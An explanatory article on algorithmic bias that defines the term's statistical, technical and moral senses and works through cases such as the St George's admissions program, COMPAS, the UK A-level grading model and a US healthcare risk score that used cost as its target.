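# AI bias and algorithmic justice: what bias means, where it enters, and how the concept is misused

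## Decisions by algorithm and the rise of the bias debate

An algorithmic decision system is software whose output makes or guides a decision about a person. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to screen job applications, and many US courts consult them when setting bail. The most common ethical objection is that they are biased, which here usually means that they treat some groups worse than others without good reason. "Bias" has other meanings, and people who argue about algorithms do not always notice which one they are using.

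### From past cases to a decision

Most of the systems in dispute make predictions. A lender, for example, wants to know whether an applicant will repay, so it turns to its records of past borrowers. For each borrower it has features (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and a label, which records whether that person defaulted. Default is the target variable, which is what the lender wants a model to predict.

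In training, a learning algorithm searches for a formula that turns the features into a number as close as possible to the label across all the past cases. In a simple version, default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, the formula gives each feature a weight, and the algorithm picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the formula's outputs and the labels. With enough data and a flexible enough formula, the output for a given set of features *x* approaches the share of people with those features who defaulted. The ideal score is *r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)*, where *Y* is the outcome and *X* the features. No programmer has to specify that debt matters, or how much. The procedure uses whatever correlates with default in the records, and it has no general way to distinguish a useful regularity from a stereotype.

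The lender then runs the formula on new applicants and gives each one a score. A score of 0.7 describes a group of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that such a score can be accurate if seven out of ten people who receive it go on to have the outcome, even if a particular one of them does not.

To turn a score into a decision, someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the lender refuses the loan. If refusing a good borrower is exactly as bad as lending to a bad one, the threshold that minimizes total loss is 0.5. If a wrongful refusal is three times worse, the threshold rises to 0.75. This weighting depends on whose losses count and for how much. That can't be determined from the data, and the lender and the applicant may well disagree about it. In some settings, such as bail, the score goes to an official who can override it.

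Institutions have a decent reason to use algorithms in decisions, because statistical models have predicted better than experts in many comparisons on fixed tasks. The models still make mistakes, and the bias debate is largely about who suffers from them.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose the lender tests its system on 100 past borrowers whose outcomes it already knows. Twenty of them defaulted. The system flags 25 people as likely defaulters, with these results:

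| | Defaulted (20) | Repaid (80) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (25)** | 15 true positives | 10 false positives |
| **Not flagged (75)** | 5 false negatives | 70 true negatives |

"Positive" here means only that the system predicts the outcome. A positive is bad news for a borrower. In hiring, where the predicted outcome might be success in the job, applicants hope for a positive, and a false negative harms them.

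The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 20 defaulters in 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, which is 10 of the 80 who repaid, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, which is 5 of the 20 defaulters, or 25%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which is 15 of the 25 flagged, or 60%.

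The same ten false positives make up 12.5% of the people who repaid and 40% of the people flagged. Both figures are correct, but their different denominators leave quite different impressions. Overall accuracy can also mislead. This system gets 85 of 100 cases right, but a system that flagged nobody would get 80 right.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the lender raises it so that the system flags only 15 people, 12 of whom defaulted, positive predictive value rises to 80% and the false positive rate drops below 4%. But the system now misses eight of the 20 defaulters, so the false negative rate rises from 25% to 40%.

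Many statistical tests for bias calculate one of these rates separately for each protected group. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex or disability, on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. A difference in the rate between groups is called a disparity. A disparity alone does not show what caused it or whether anyone has done wrong.

US law has two main ways to establish discrimination, which Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than people in a similar position because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that appears neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. Edenberg and Wood (2023),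 in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, apply both concepts to software. An algorithm that explicitly considers a protected trait can amount to disparate treatment, and one with a disproportionate effect can amount to disparate impact if the business has no justification for it. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal employment agency's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, but the opinion changes neither the statute nor the right of private plaintiffs to sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) reported in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

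### St George's, 1979 to 1988

Discrimination by software is older than the present boom in machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, set out to automate the initial screening of student applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, this screening rejected three-quarters of applicants, while about 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so it decided most people's chances. Franglen wanted to save labour and hoped that a program would be more consistent than a panel of assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, and wrote rules to imitate their choices.

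Lowry and Macpherson (1988) reported in *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the program's gradings correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's by 1979 and that it did all the initial selection by 1982. The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and marked applicants down for it.

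Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found this out late in 1986 when he walked past an open door and came across an administrator, William Evans, entering applications. Collier asked him to enter the same candidate first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. Higher scores were worse, and Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that the score rose from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant a rejection. IEEE Spectrum reports penalties of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman. It describes these points as subtracted rather than added, but together they match the 18-point gap Collier recalls.

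Evans had raised the problem two years before, and his manager had told him to keep it confidential. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister confirmed in Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). In American legal terms, this was a clear case of disparate treatment.

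Lowry and Macpherson insisted that the program had introduced no new bias and merely reflected what the panel was already doing. They noted that 12% of students at St George's had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, where no comparable program had come to light. As their editorial conceded, those figures prove little without knowing the ethnicity of each school's applicants, which the national form did not record. The Commission recommended that it should. But it seems quite possible that selectors elsewhere were doing as badly or worse. The program at St George's, however, followed a written rule, so an outsider could change one entry, leave everything else alone and see how the score changed, which nobody can do with a committee.

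### How bias became the central question

In *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Birhane (2026) traces concern about algorithmic bias to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped computerise banking in the 1950s and came to think that such systems entrenched existing hierarchies. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified the kinds of bias in computer systems. The topic remained mostly a specialist one for the next two decades.

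In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict reoffending, made more damaging errors about Black defendants than about white ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the resulting dispute with starting the literature on algorithmic fairness. Also in 2016, the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst analysed how software can discriminate without anyone intending it, for instance through proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for something else, as a postcode can stand in for race. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis products performed unequally by gender and skin tone. The same year, the press reported that an experimental Amazon recruiting tool had penalised women.

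In the autumn of 2017, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan were already teaching courses on fairness in machine learning at Cornell, Berkeley and Princeton respectively, as they recount in *About the book*. The description of a 2018 tutorial at the ICML conference, *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, refers to an "explosion of competing mathematical definitions" of fairness. Narayanan listed 21 of them that year and did not intend the list to be complete.

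People had long had other complaints about computers and power, but bias probably became the focus partly because it can be measured. The COMPAS dispute was about error rates, and it led many researchers to assume that some formula must matter to fairness, an assumption the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls controversial. Narayanan similarly argues, in a point Edenberg and Wood take up, that disparate impact became the prevailing idea of unintentional algorithmic discrimination partly because researchers can measure it with existing data from one setting at one moment. Harms that build up over a lifetime or across several institutions are much harder to measure.

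### Responsible AI and algorithmic justice

Companies and governments responded with lists of principles. Google published one in June 2018 that included a commitment to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. In the spring of 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own principles. "Responsible AI" became a common name for these principles and for the tools and office routines meant to put them into practice. Some of the tools are documents, such as datasheets, which record where training data came from, and model cards, which present key facts about a model in a standard form. Others are software, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for detecting and reducing measured bias.

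Bias testing is one part of responsible AI. Schwartz and colleagues list the control of harmful bias alongside accuracy, privacy, safety, security and other properties, and add that responsible AI also concerns whether a system does what its makers claim. A résumé screener that rejected men and women at the same rate but picked candidates no better than a lottery would fail on that last point.

The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy and research organisation, did much to popularise the phrase "algorithmic justice". Buolamwini launched it in 2016 with a TED talk about her own experience of algorithmic discrimination. The League combines research with art and campaigning, and says it aims to strengthen the "voice and choice" of the communities that AI affects most. It describes some AI systems as "unregulated and, at times, unwanted". A company practising responsible AI typically asks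 how to build a system well, while someone demanding algorithmic justice may also ask whether anyone should build it and who gets to refuse. The demand applies to the institution as well as the software, so equal scores or equal error rates would not be enough to meet it. Edenberg and Wood draw on the philosopher John Rawls for a similar view. Rawls held that any institution that shapes people's prospects in life must first be just, however efficient it is, and algorithms now influence decisions in credit, housing, employment and criminal justice.

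Both camps rely heavily on the word "bias", which critics say is used too loosely. Edenberg and Wood find it applied to everything from a neutral deviation from a standard to outright injustice, and they think this confusion makes it harder to deal with clear cases of discrimination. Critics also say that talk of bias pushes aside questions of justice, power and responsibility. Birhane reports the view of Black feminist and other scholars that such an abstract term makes racism or misogyny in deployed systems more palatable, and makes the harm seem like a technical accident that nobody in particular has to answer for.

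## What "bias" means when it is said of an algorithm

Someone who calls a loan model biased may mean that its estimates are too high on average, that it rests on assumptions the data do not prove, that somebody's prejudice shaped it, or that it treats some applicants unjustly. Engineers also use the word for a number inside a neural network. Only some of these are faults, and a model can have one without the others.

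### Errors that do not average out

In statistics, bias is a property of a method of estimation. Let *θ* be the true value of some quantity and *θ̂* the estimate that the method produces from a sample. Different samples give different estimates, and *E[θ̂]* is their average over all the samples one might have drawn. Then:

*Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ*

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, Stinson (2022) imagines a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a bulletin board. Tall people are more likely to sign it, so the average height will come out too high no matter how often the researchers repeat the survey. Stinson also counts the gap between a single random sample and the population as bias. Most statisticians would call that sampling error, because it averages to zero over many random samples.

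Statisticians often accept some bias on purpose. Suppose a lender wants to estimate the default rate in a small town where it has had only four borrowers. The true rate, unknown to the lender, is 30%, and the national rate is 20%. If the lender uses the share of defaulters among its four borrowers, the estimate is unbiased, but it can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 23 percentage points. If the lender instead uses the midpoint between that share and the national rate, the estimate averages 25%, a bias of −5 points, but its typical error falls to 12.5 points because the midpoint varies only half as much from sample to sample. Average squared error equals bias squared plus variance, so a slightly biased estimate can have a smaller typical error than an unbiased one if its variance is much lower.

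### Assumptions and adjustable constants

A learning algorithm also needs assumptions that its data cannot supply. Suppose a lender records four yes-or-no facts about each borrower, which makes 16 possible combinations, and suppose that borrowers with the same combination either all repay or all default. If the records cover ten combinations, there are 2⁶ = 64 rules that fit every past case but differ in their predictions for the other six. For any one of those six, 32 rules predict default and 32 predict repayment. Without an assumption that favors some rules over others, an algorithm can reproduce the records but has no basis for predicting whether an applicant with one of those six combinations will repay.

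Computer scientists use "inductive bias" for whatever leads a learning algorithm to choose one rule over others that fit its data equally well. It may be a preference for simple rules, or an assumption that applicants who resemble each other will behave similarly. Tom Mitchell's 1980 technical report set out the need for such assumptions, and *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) describes it as foundational. The primer's everyday example of a useful tendency is autocorrect, which would be worthless if it considered "teh" as likely as "the".

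An inductive bias can still do harm. A preference for simple rules might lead a lender's model to treat debt the same way for two groups even though debt predicts default in only one of them. The remedy would be a better assumption, since an algorithm with no assumptions cannot generalise.

The bias parameter of a neural network is a humbler thing. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, adds a constant *b*, and passes the total through a function *f*:

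*output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*

The constant *b* is the bias. Suppose a unit switches on when its weighted inputs plus *b* total more than zero, and the weighted inputs add up to 3. The unit stays off if *b* is −4 and switches on if *b* is −2. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) traces this use of the word to ADALINE, a network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960. A programmer who deleted every bias parameter from a hiring model would probably make it less accurate and would have no reason to expect it to become fairer.

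### Prejudice and injustice

In ordinary speech "bias" usually suggests prejudice. *The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony 2022) describes the common meaning as an unfair prejudging, or an improper favouring of one person's interests over another's. Antony thinks the more basic meaning is just a tendency, as when a coin lands on one face more often than the other. Prejudice is a state of mind, and the formula in a loan model has no attitude towards anyone. If bias means prejudice, it would have to belong to the people who built the model or whose decisions it imitates, like the selectors at St George's.

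But people can suffer injustice even when nobody is prejudiced. Susan King Roth found that a mechanical lever voting machine displayed text well above the eye level of some voters. This put short people, many of them elderly women, at a disadvantage, regardless of how the designers felt about elderly women.

*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report that used Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 framework, calls a technology biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. It discriminates unfairly if it denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high makes a systematic error, but it normally wrongs nobody.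 If a clerk's typing mistake denies one borrower a loan, the result is unfair but not systematic.

Friedman and Nissenbaum divide bias into three types according to its origin:

- Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that usually predate the system. It can enter without anyone noticing. Friedman and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Huff and Cooper, which showed that designers of educational software sometimes unknowingly suited it to boys more than to girls.
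- Technical bias comes from the way designers solve technical problems, for instance when they turn a judgement of quality into a number. Punch-card voting systems in the United States needed long written instructions, and less educated voters were more likely to spoil their ballots.
- Emergent bias appears only when people use the system, often after the users or their values have changed. Educational games that reward competition can hold back pupils from cultures that favour cooperation.

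Stinson thinks these types are too coarse, and gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps in the road during car journeys and reported them so that a city could direct its repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so sent more reports. The bias might count as preexisting, because the inequality in phone ownership came first. It might also be technical, because the app needed a particular kind of phone, or emergent, because the actual users were not the ones the designers had expected. The case shows how hard it can be to assign a bias to a single type. It is less of a problem for the definition of bias itself, which depends only on whether poorer neighbourhoods systematically and unfairly lost out on repairs.

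### Deviation from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias much more broadly, as deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal, social or psychological, and something can be biased by one standard but not by another. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Both professions deviate from the population, so both show statistical bias. Whether either shows moral bias depends on what caused the imbalance and on what a just distribution of jobs would look like. Danks and London accept that a shortage of women is more suspicious than a shortage of men, given the history of discrimination against women at work, but the percentages alone are not enough to decide either case.

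They then list five kinds of algorithmic bias, according to where the deviation arises.

| Kind | Where the deviation arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data bias | The data differ from the population, or from the moral ideal, that the system should serve | A self-driving car for the whole United States learns only from Pittsburgh and picks up local driving customs |
| Algorithmic focus bias | The algorithm uses information it should not use, or leaves out information that would help | A model considers a trait that the law forbids it to consider |
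| Algorithmic processing bias | The calculation itself departs from a neutral one | A lender pulls a small town's default rate towards the national rate |
| Transfer context bias | People use the system outside the setting it was made for | A research hospital's software goes to a rural clinic that has fewer resources |
| Interpretation bias | The user takes the output to mean something it does not | A surveillance system treats a high score for "identity uncertain" as if it meant "probably dangerous" |

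Even the car in the first row is biased only relative to a national standard, and it may be unbiased relative to Pittsburgh's.

Focus bias can force a choice between standards. Suppose that sex helps to predict an outcome but the law forbids its use. A model that includes sex is biased by the legal standard, while one that omits it may be biased by the statistical standard. Danks and London conclude that in such cases nobody can build a system that is unbiased by every standard. They add a harder variant, in which sex is correlated with a trait that an employer could legitimately consider but cannot measure. They leave open whether the employer may use sex as a stand-in for that trait.

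They also describe biases that someone might want. Developers of a system for allocating healthcare could train it on data that reflect the population as it ought to be, so that the system does not perpetuate an unjust status quo. That would introduce statistical bias to avoid moral bias. They therefore consider the bare accusation of bias uninformative, because it leaves out which standard the system deviates from, by how much, and whether the deviation is objectionable.

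### Five points on a performance rating

An invented example shows how much can depend on the standard. Men and women at a company perform equally well, averaging 70 out of 100. Supervisors rate the men accurately, at 70, but rate the women at 65. A model trained on these ratings learns to predict 70 for men and 65 for women, and someone proposes to correct it by adding 5 points to every woman's predicted score.

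| Average score for women | Bias relative to the ratings | Bias relative to performance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model: 65 | 65 − 65 = 0 | 65 − 70 = −5 |
| Corrected model: 70 | 70 − 65 = +5 | 70 − 70 = 0 |

An engineer who tests the original model against the company's records will find no bias, and a woman who loses a promotion because of the model can rightly say that it is biased against her. They do not contradict each other because they are comparing the score with different standards, so anyone who claims bias has to name the standard they are using.

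One standard is easier to check than the other. The company has the ratings on file, but they would be the same whether supervisors were harsh or the women really did perform at 65. Telling these apart would take evidence that does not depend on the supervisors, such as sales figures or a blind assessment of the work. Without it, the corrected model will look worse, because its average squared error on women's ratings goes up by 25. Edenberg and Wood mention this weakness when they discuss statistical bias as a definition of fairness. The definition takes no account of bias in the underlying data.

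The law may set yet another standard. Suppose the original model never used anyone's sex but gave women lower scores because of other entries in their files, such as career breaks. To add the 5 points, the company would have to give the software each person's sex, and using that information might itself be unlawful.

Emory and Grossman maintain that discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. That seems wrong, at least without qualification. The original model is statistically biased only if performance is the standard. A lender that charged one sex more based on perfectly accurate default statistics would have no statistical bias, but it could still be discriminating illegally.

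For some systems, it is hard to name any standard for judging bias. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, point out that "biased" always means biased relative to something. In lending or hiring, that can be a law or a benchmark. They argue that there is no such standard for general use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. If someone asks a chatbot for a short story, there is no decision to audit and no correct answer to compare the story with. They would rather ask what position the model's text expresses and who put it there. They accept that researchers can still measure bias in narrow tasks, such as which pronoun a model inserts into a template. And when an employer uses a chatbot to rank applicants, the usual hiring standards apply.

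### Bias as broken symmetry

According to the review article *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), defining bias as deviation from a standard is too broad. Burglary deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, but nobody calls it a bias. For a narrower definition, the article draws on the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who argues in *Bias* (2022) that objectionable biases are systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness. Kelly recognises that this definition also has awkward cases, such as someone who always makes the same mistake in long division, whom we would not normally call biased. He also suggests that in typical cases of bias the norm is one of symmetry, which requires people to treat like cases alike in whatever respect matters.

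The review article builds on this suggestion and defines bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. A biased coin fits this definition because it breaks the symmetry between heads and tails. The program at St George's also fits. Let *s(x)* be the score for an application *x*, and let *g* be the operation that changes the applicant's race and sex and nothing else. Symmetry requires that *s(g(x)) = s(x)*. When Collier tested the program by applying *g*, the two scores differed.

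Many asymmetries are harmless or necessary on this account. A data set should be lopsided if the world it describes is lopsided, and a credit score has to distinguish people who will probably repay from people who probably won't. According to the article, an asymmetry can be unacceptable because it makes part of the system inaccurate, distributes resources or attention unfairly, or breaks a valid rule about how to reach decisions. These grounds can overlap. If a food charity promises to rank requests by need and then puts certain neighbourhoods at the bottom regardless, it breaks its own rule and probably treats those neighbourhoods unfairly. The article does not treat the grounds as a mechanical test, and allows that even an unfair inequality may be acceptable if the system benefits the worst off and nobody can build a less unfair one.

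The symmetry definition depends heavily on the words "relevant in the context", as an example in a review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* shows. A basketball referee always penalises the attacker in a certain kind of collision, although the rules blame the defender, and he does this to both teams equally. The reviewer considers him incompetent but not biased, and uses the case against Kelly's definition, which would count him as biased because he departs from the rules systematically. The symmetry definition seems to do better, because the referee treats the two teams alike. Yet he does not treat attackers and defenders alike, and an attacker might well call him biased. The definition gives the right answer only after someone has decided which symmetry matters, and people in disputes about algorithms often disagree about that.

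Philosophers also disagree about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that it does, though that view has an obvious difficulty with talk of biased coins. Gabbrielle Johnson connects bias with underdetermination, the gap between evidence and conclusion that an inductive bias fills. Kelly answers both in *In Defense of Bias*, and argues against Johnson that many typical cases of bias are not best understood in terms of underdetermination. For instance, a referee who favours the home side may have had a perfect view of the foul. Edenberg and Wood object to neutral definitions on political grounds, because they fear that such definitions take the force out of public complaints.

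### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun in a 2020 argument with Timnit Gebru, have blamed biased results on the data rather than the algorithm. A common version of the argument is that algorithms are mathematics and mathematics is neutral. Emory and Grossman's example of a loaded die gives this some support. A gambler who secretly uses the die cheats the other players. But students whose teacher has invited them to roll as many sixes as they can by any means may make an identical die without wronging anyone. If the same die is unfair in one setting but not in another, the unfairness seems to lie in how it is used.

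Stinson replies that the two sides mean different things by "algorithm". The claim that an algorithm is biased sounds silly if the word means a piece of pure mathematics, but is obviously true of some systems if it means a whole decision system, with its data, staff and institution. Stinson prefers a meaning between these two, close to how computer scientists use the word, in which an algorithm is a set of rules for performing a specific task. Under this definition, the same rules can be fair for one task and biased for another.

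Alphabetical order is a simple example. In the 2020/21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to virtual classes alphabetically before they had hired enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson contrasts this with a university exam in which students with Z surnames sat in a separate hall. All but one of about 80 were Asian, but they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, so the sorting did them no harm. The Toronto case also suggests that better data cannot cure every bias, since the list of names was already correct.

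A standard statistical method can produce the same kind of result. The k-means algorithm sorts data points into *k* clusters and places a centre in each to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their centres. Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues showing that this can leave a small, distant group badly served. Suppose a council uses the method to site two clinics along a road. Fifty people live at kilometre 0, fifty at kilometre 10 and two at kilometre 20. The total is smallest with one clinic at kilometre 0 and the other at about kilometre 10.4. A hundred people then live within 400 metres of a clinic, and the remaining two live 9.6 kilometres away. Although the data are complete and accurate, the choice to minimise a total produces this result because two people carry little weight in it.

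Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective to make it fairer. One way is to minimise the average squared distance for whichever group is worse off. If the council treats the two distant residents as one group and everyone else as the other, the second clinic moves to about kilometre 15.9. The two residents are then 4.1 kilometres from it, but fifty others have to travel 5.9 kilometres. Many people would consider that a bad trade-off. The example supports Stinson's claim that the choice of objective can favour one group over another, but it does not show that the more equal objective is always more just.

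Stinson's more serious case is the algorithm that adjusted A-level grades in the UK in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. These grades decide university places. The model tied pupils so closely to their school's past results that nobody could get an A* at a school that had never produced one. On average, grades rose for pupils at fee-paying schools and fell for pupils at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. Although past results reflect old inequalities, the restriction on A*s came from the model, because a record that no pupil at a school has ever had an A* does not imply that none ever will.

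Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "algorithm", and people can settle it by defining the word. But Stinson is right on the substantive point that design choices can produce unfair results even when the data are accurate.

Stinson treats where a bias is located and who is responsible for it as separate questions. Data may be biased even if the people who collected them were careful, and programmers who mean well can still build an unfair model. To judge degrees of blame, Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one should have noticed. Stinson considers the researchers Wu and Zhang negligent for training a model in 2016 to detect "criminality" from photographs of faces, because the record of nineteenth-century attempts to do the same was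 easy to find. The Toronto school boards are a less clear case, because it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen how a shortage of teachers would affect an alphabetical list.

Confusing where a fault lies with who is responsible for it can give people an excuse. When Stanford Hospital distributed its first Covid vaccines, it passed over resident doctors who were treating Covid patients and included senior staff who had no contact with patients. The trustees blamed "the algorithm". The fault may have been in the algorithm, but people had chosen its rules and decided to follow it.

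## How bias enters through the target, the labels and the data

Before anyone trains a model, people have to decide what it should predict, how to record that outcome in past cases, and whose cases to include. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use two invented cases to show why it matters which of these decisions went wrong. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She retrains it with records of more women who had heart attacks, and it improves. A colleague is hiring laboratory technicians with a model trained on people's ratings of past candidates, and it seldom recommends women. He also adds data on many more women, but nothing changes. More data helped her model because it had too few examples of women's heart attacks, but it didn't help his because the original ratings undervalued women and so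 did the new ones.

Suresh and Guttag express the difference in symbols. A sampling step *s* selects people from a population. A measurement step then records features *X′* in place of the true features *X*, and a label *Y′* in place of the true outcome *Y*. The designers want a function from *X* to *Y*, but training gives them one from *X′* to *Y′*. Collecting more records changes only *s*, so it cannot fix a label that measures the wrong thing.

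They list seven sources of harm:

| Source | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads the model to harmful results |
| Representation bias | The data contain too few examples of some part of the population |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real thing, or a worse one for some groups |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same features mean different things |
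| Learning bias | A modelling choice, such as the objective, widens gaps in performance |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will serve |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for a different problem from the one it was built to solve |

The first three arise while people are assembling the data. The categories overlap, and one system can suffer from several of them.

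### Choosing what to predict

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines each step of data mining, the automated search for useful patterns in large sets of records, to find where discrimination can enter. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already presented the analysis in plain words to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The first step is defining the problem. An employer who wants the "best" applicants has to choose a measurable definition of "best", such as sales, supervisors' ratings or length of stay. Reasonable people will disagree about which to use, and each choice may affect protected groups differently.

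The best-documented example comes from American healthcare. Hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software that scores patients to find those who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

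The software took in a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Its target was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and doctors were asked to consider enrolling any of their patients above the 55th.

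Outside researchers can usually see only what a commercial system puts out. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores, its target and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. They tested whether patients of both races with the same score *R* had the same average outcome:

*E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]*

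The researchers first used health as *Y*, and the algorithm did badly. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illnesses that doctors overlook, but clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. When the researchers then used costs as *Y*, the algorithm did well. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

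Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Care for a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than care for a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Earlier research suggests several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments or fitting them around work and child care, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes towards Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

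To see how much the target mattered, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, varying only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
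| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The model that predicts illness is somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

The paper's headline figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the original algorithm's cut-off for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. These swaps used each patient's actual health that year, which no one can know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the target could achieve.

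The manufacturer repeated the analysis using its own data on 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to change the target to one that combined health with cost, and left the rest of the system alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was in some ways a reasonable target. The programmes exist partly to save money, sicker patients do cost more on average, and the whole industry used the same target. But routine testing that checks predictions only against the chosen target cannot reveal that the target was a bad choice. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a second measure of what the hospital wanted to know.

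### Labels that depend on who was looking

Even a well-chosen target can have label bias, meaning that its labels are wrong more often for some groups than for others. Police departments want to predict crime, but they have records of arrests. Someone who commits an offence in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested than someone who commits the same offence elsewhere. In an earlier version of their framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), Suresh and Guttag say that this difference contributed to the higher false positive rate of COMPAS for Black defendants. That is plausible but hard to verify, partly because the people who counted the errors had to measure reoffending by rearrest.

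Suresh and Guttag distinguish random noise, which does little lasting damage to a model if there is enough data, from errors that differ between groups, which do more harm. If a company watches the workers at one factory more closely than those at another, it will record more mistakes there even if the work is equally good. Doctors are more likely to miss a condition in women when a symptom is pain the patient has to report, so a diagnosis is a less accurate proxy for having the condition in women than in men.

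Fraud records have the same weakness. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 households on a benefit, and 100 in each are committing fraud. Inspectors check 300 households at random in the first district and 100 in the second, and find 30 and 10 cases. A model that treats every unchecked household as honest will learn that fraud is three times as common in the first district. Leaving out the unchecked households would correct this error, because the rate among checked households is 10% in both districts. In practice, however, inspectors usually act on suspicion, so the households they check differ from the others in ways that the file may not record. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications, learned from past investigations of this kind. If police or inspectors use a model's predictions to decide where to look, those predictions will also affect the next set of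 records.

The labels in hiring data are often someone's opinion. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges. A model trained on those decisions can learn to reject these graduates too.

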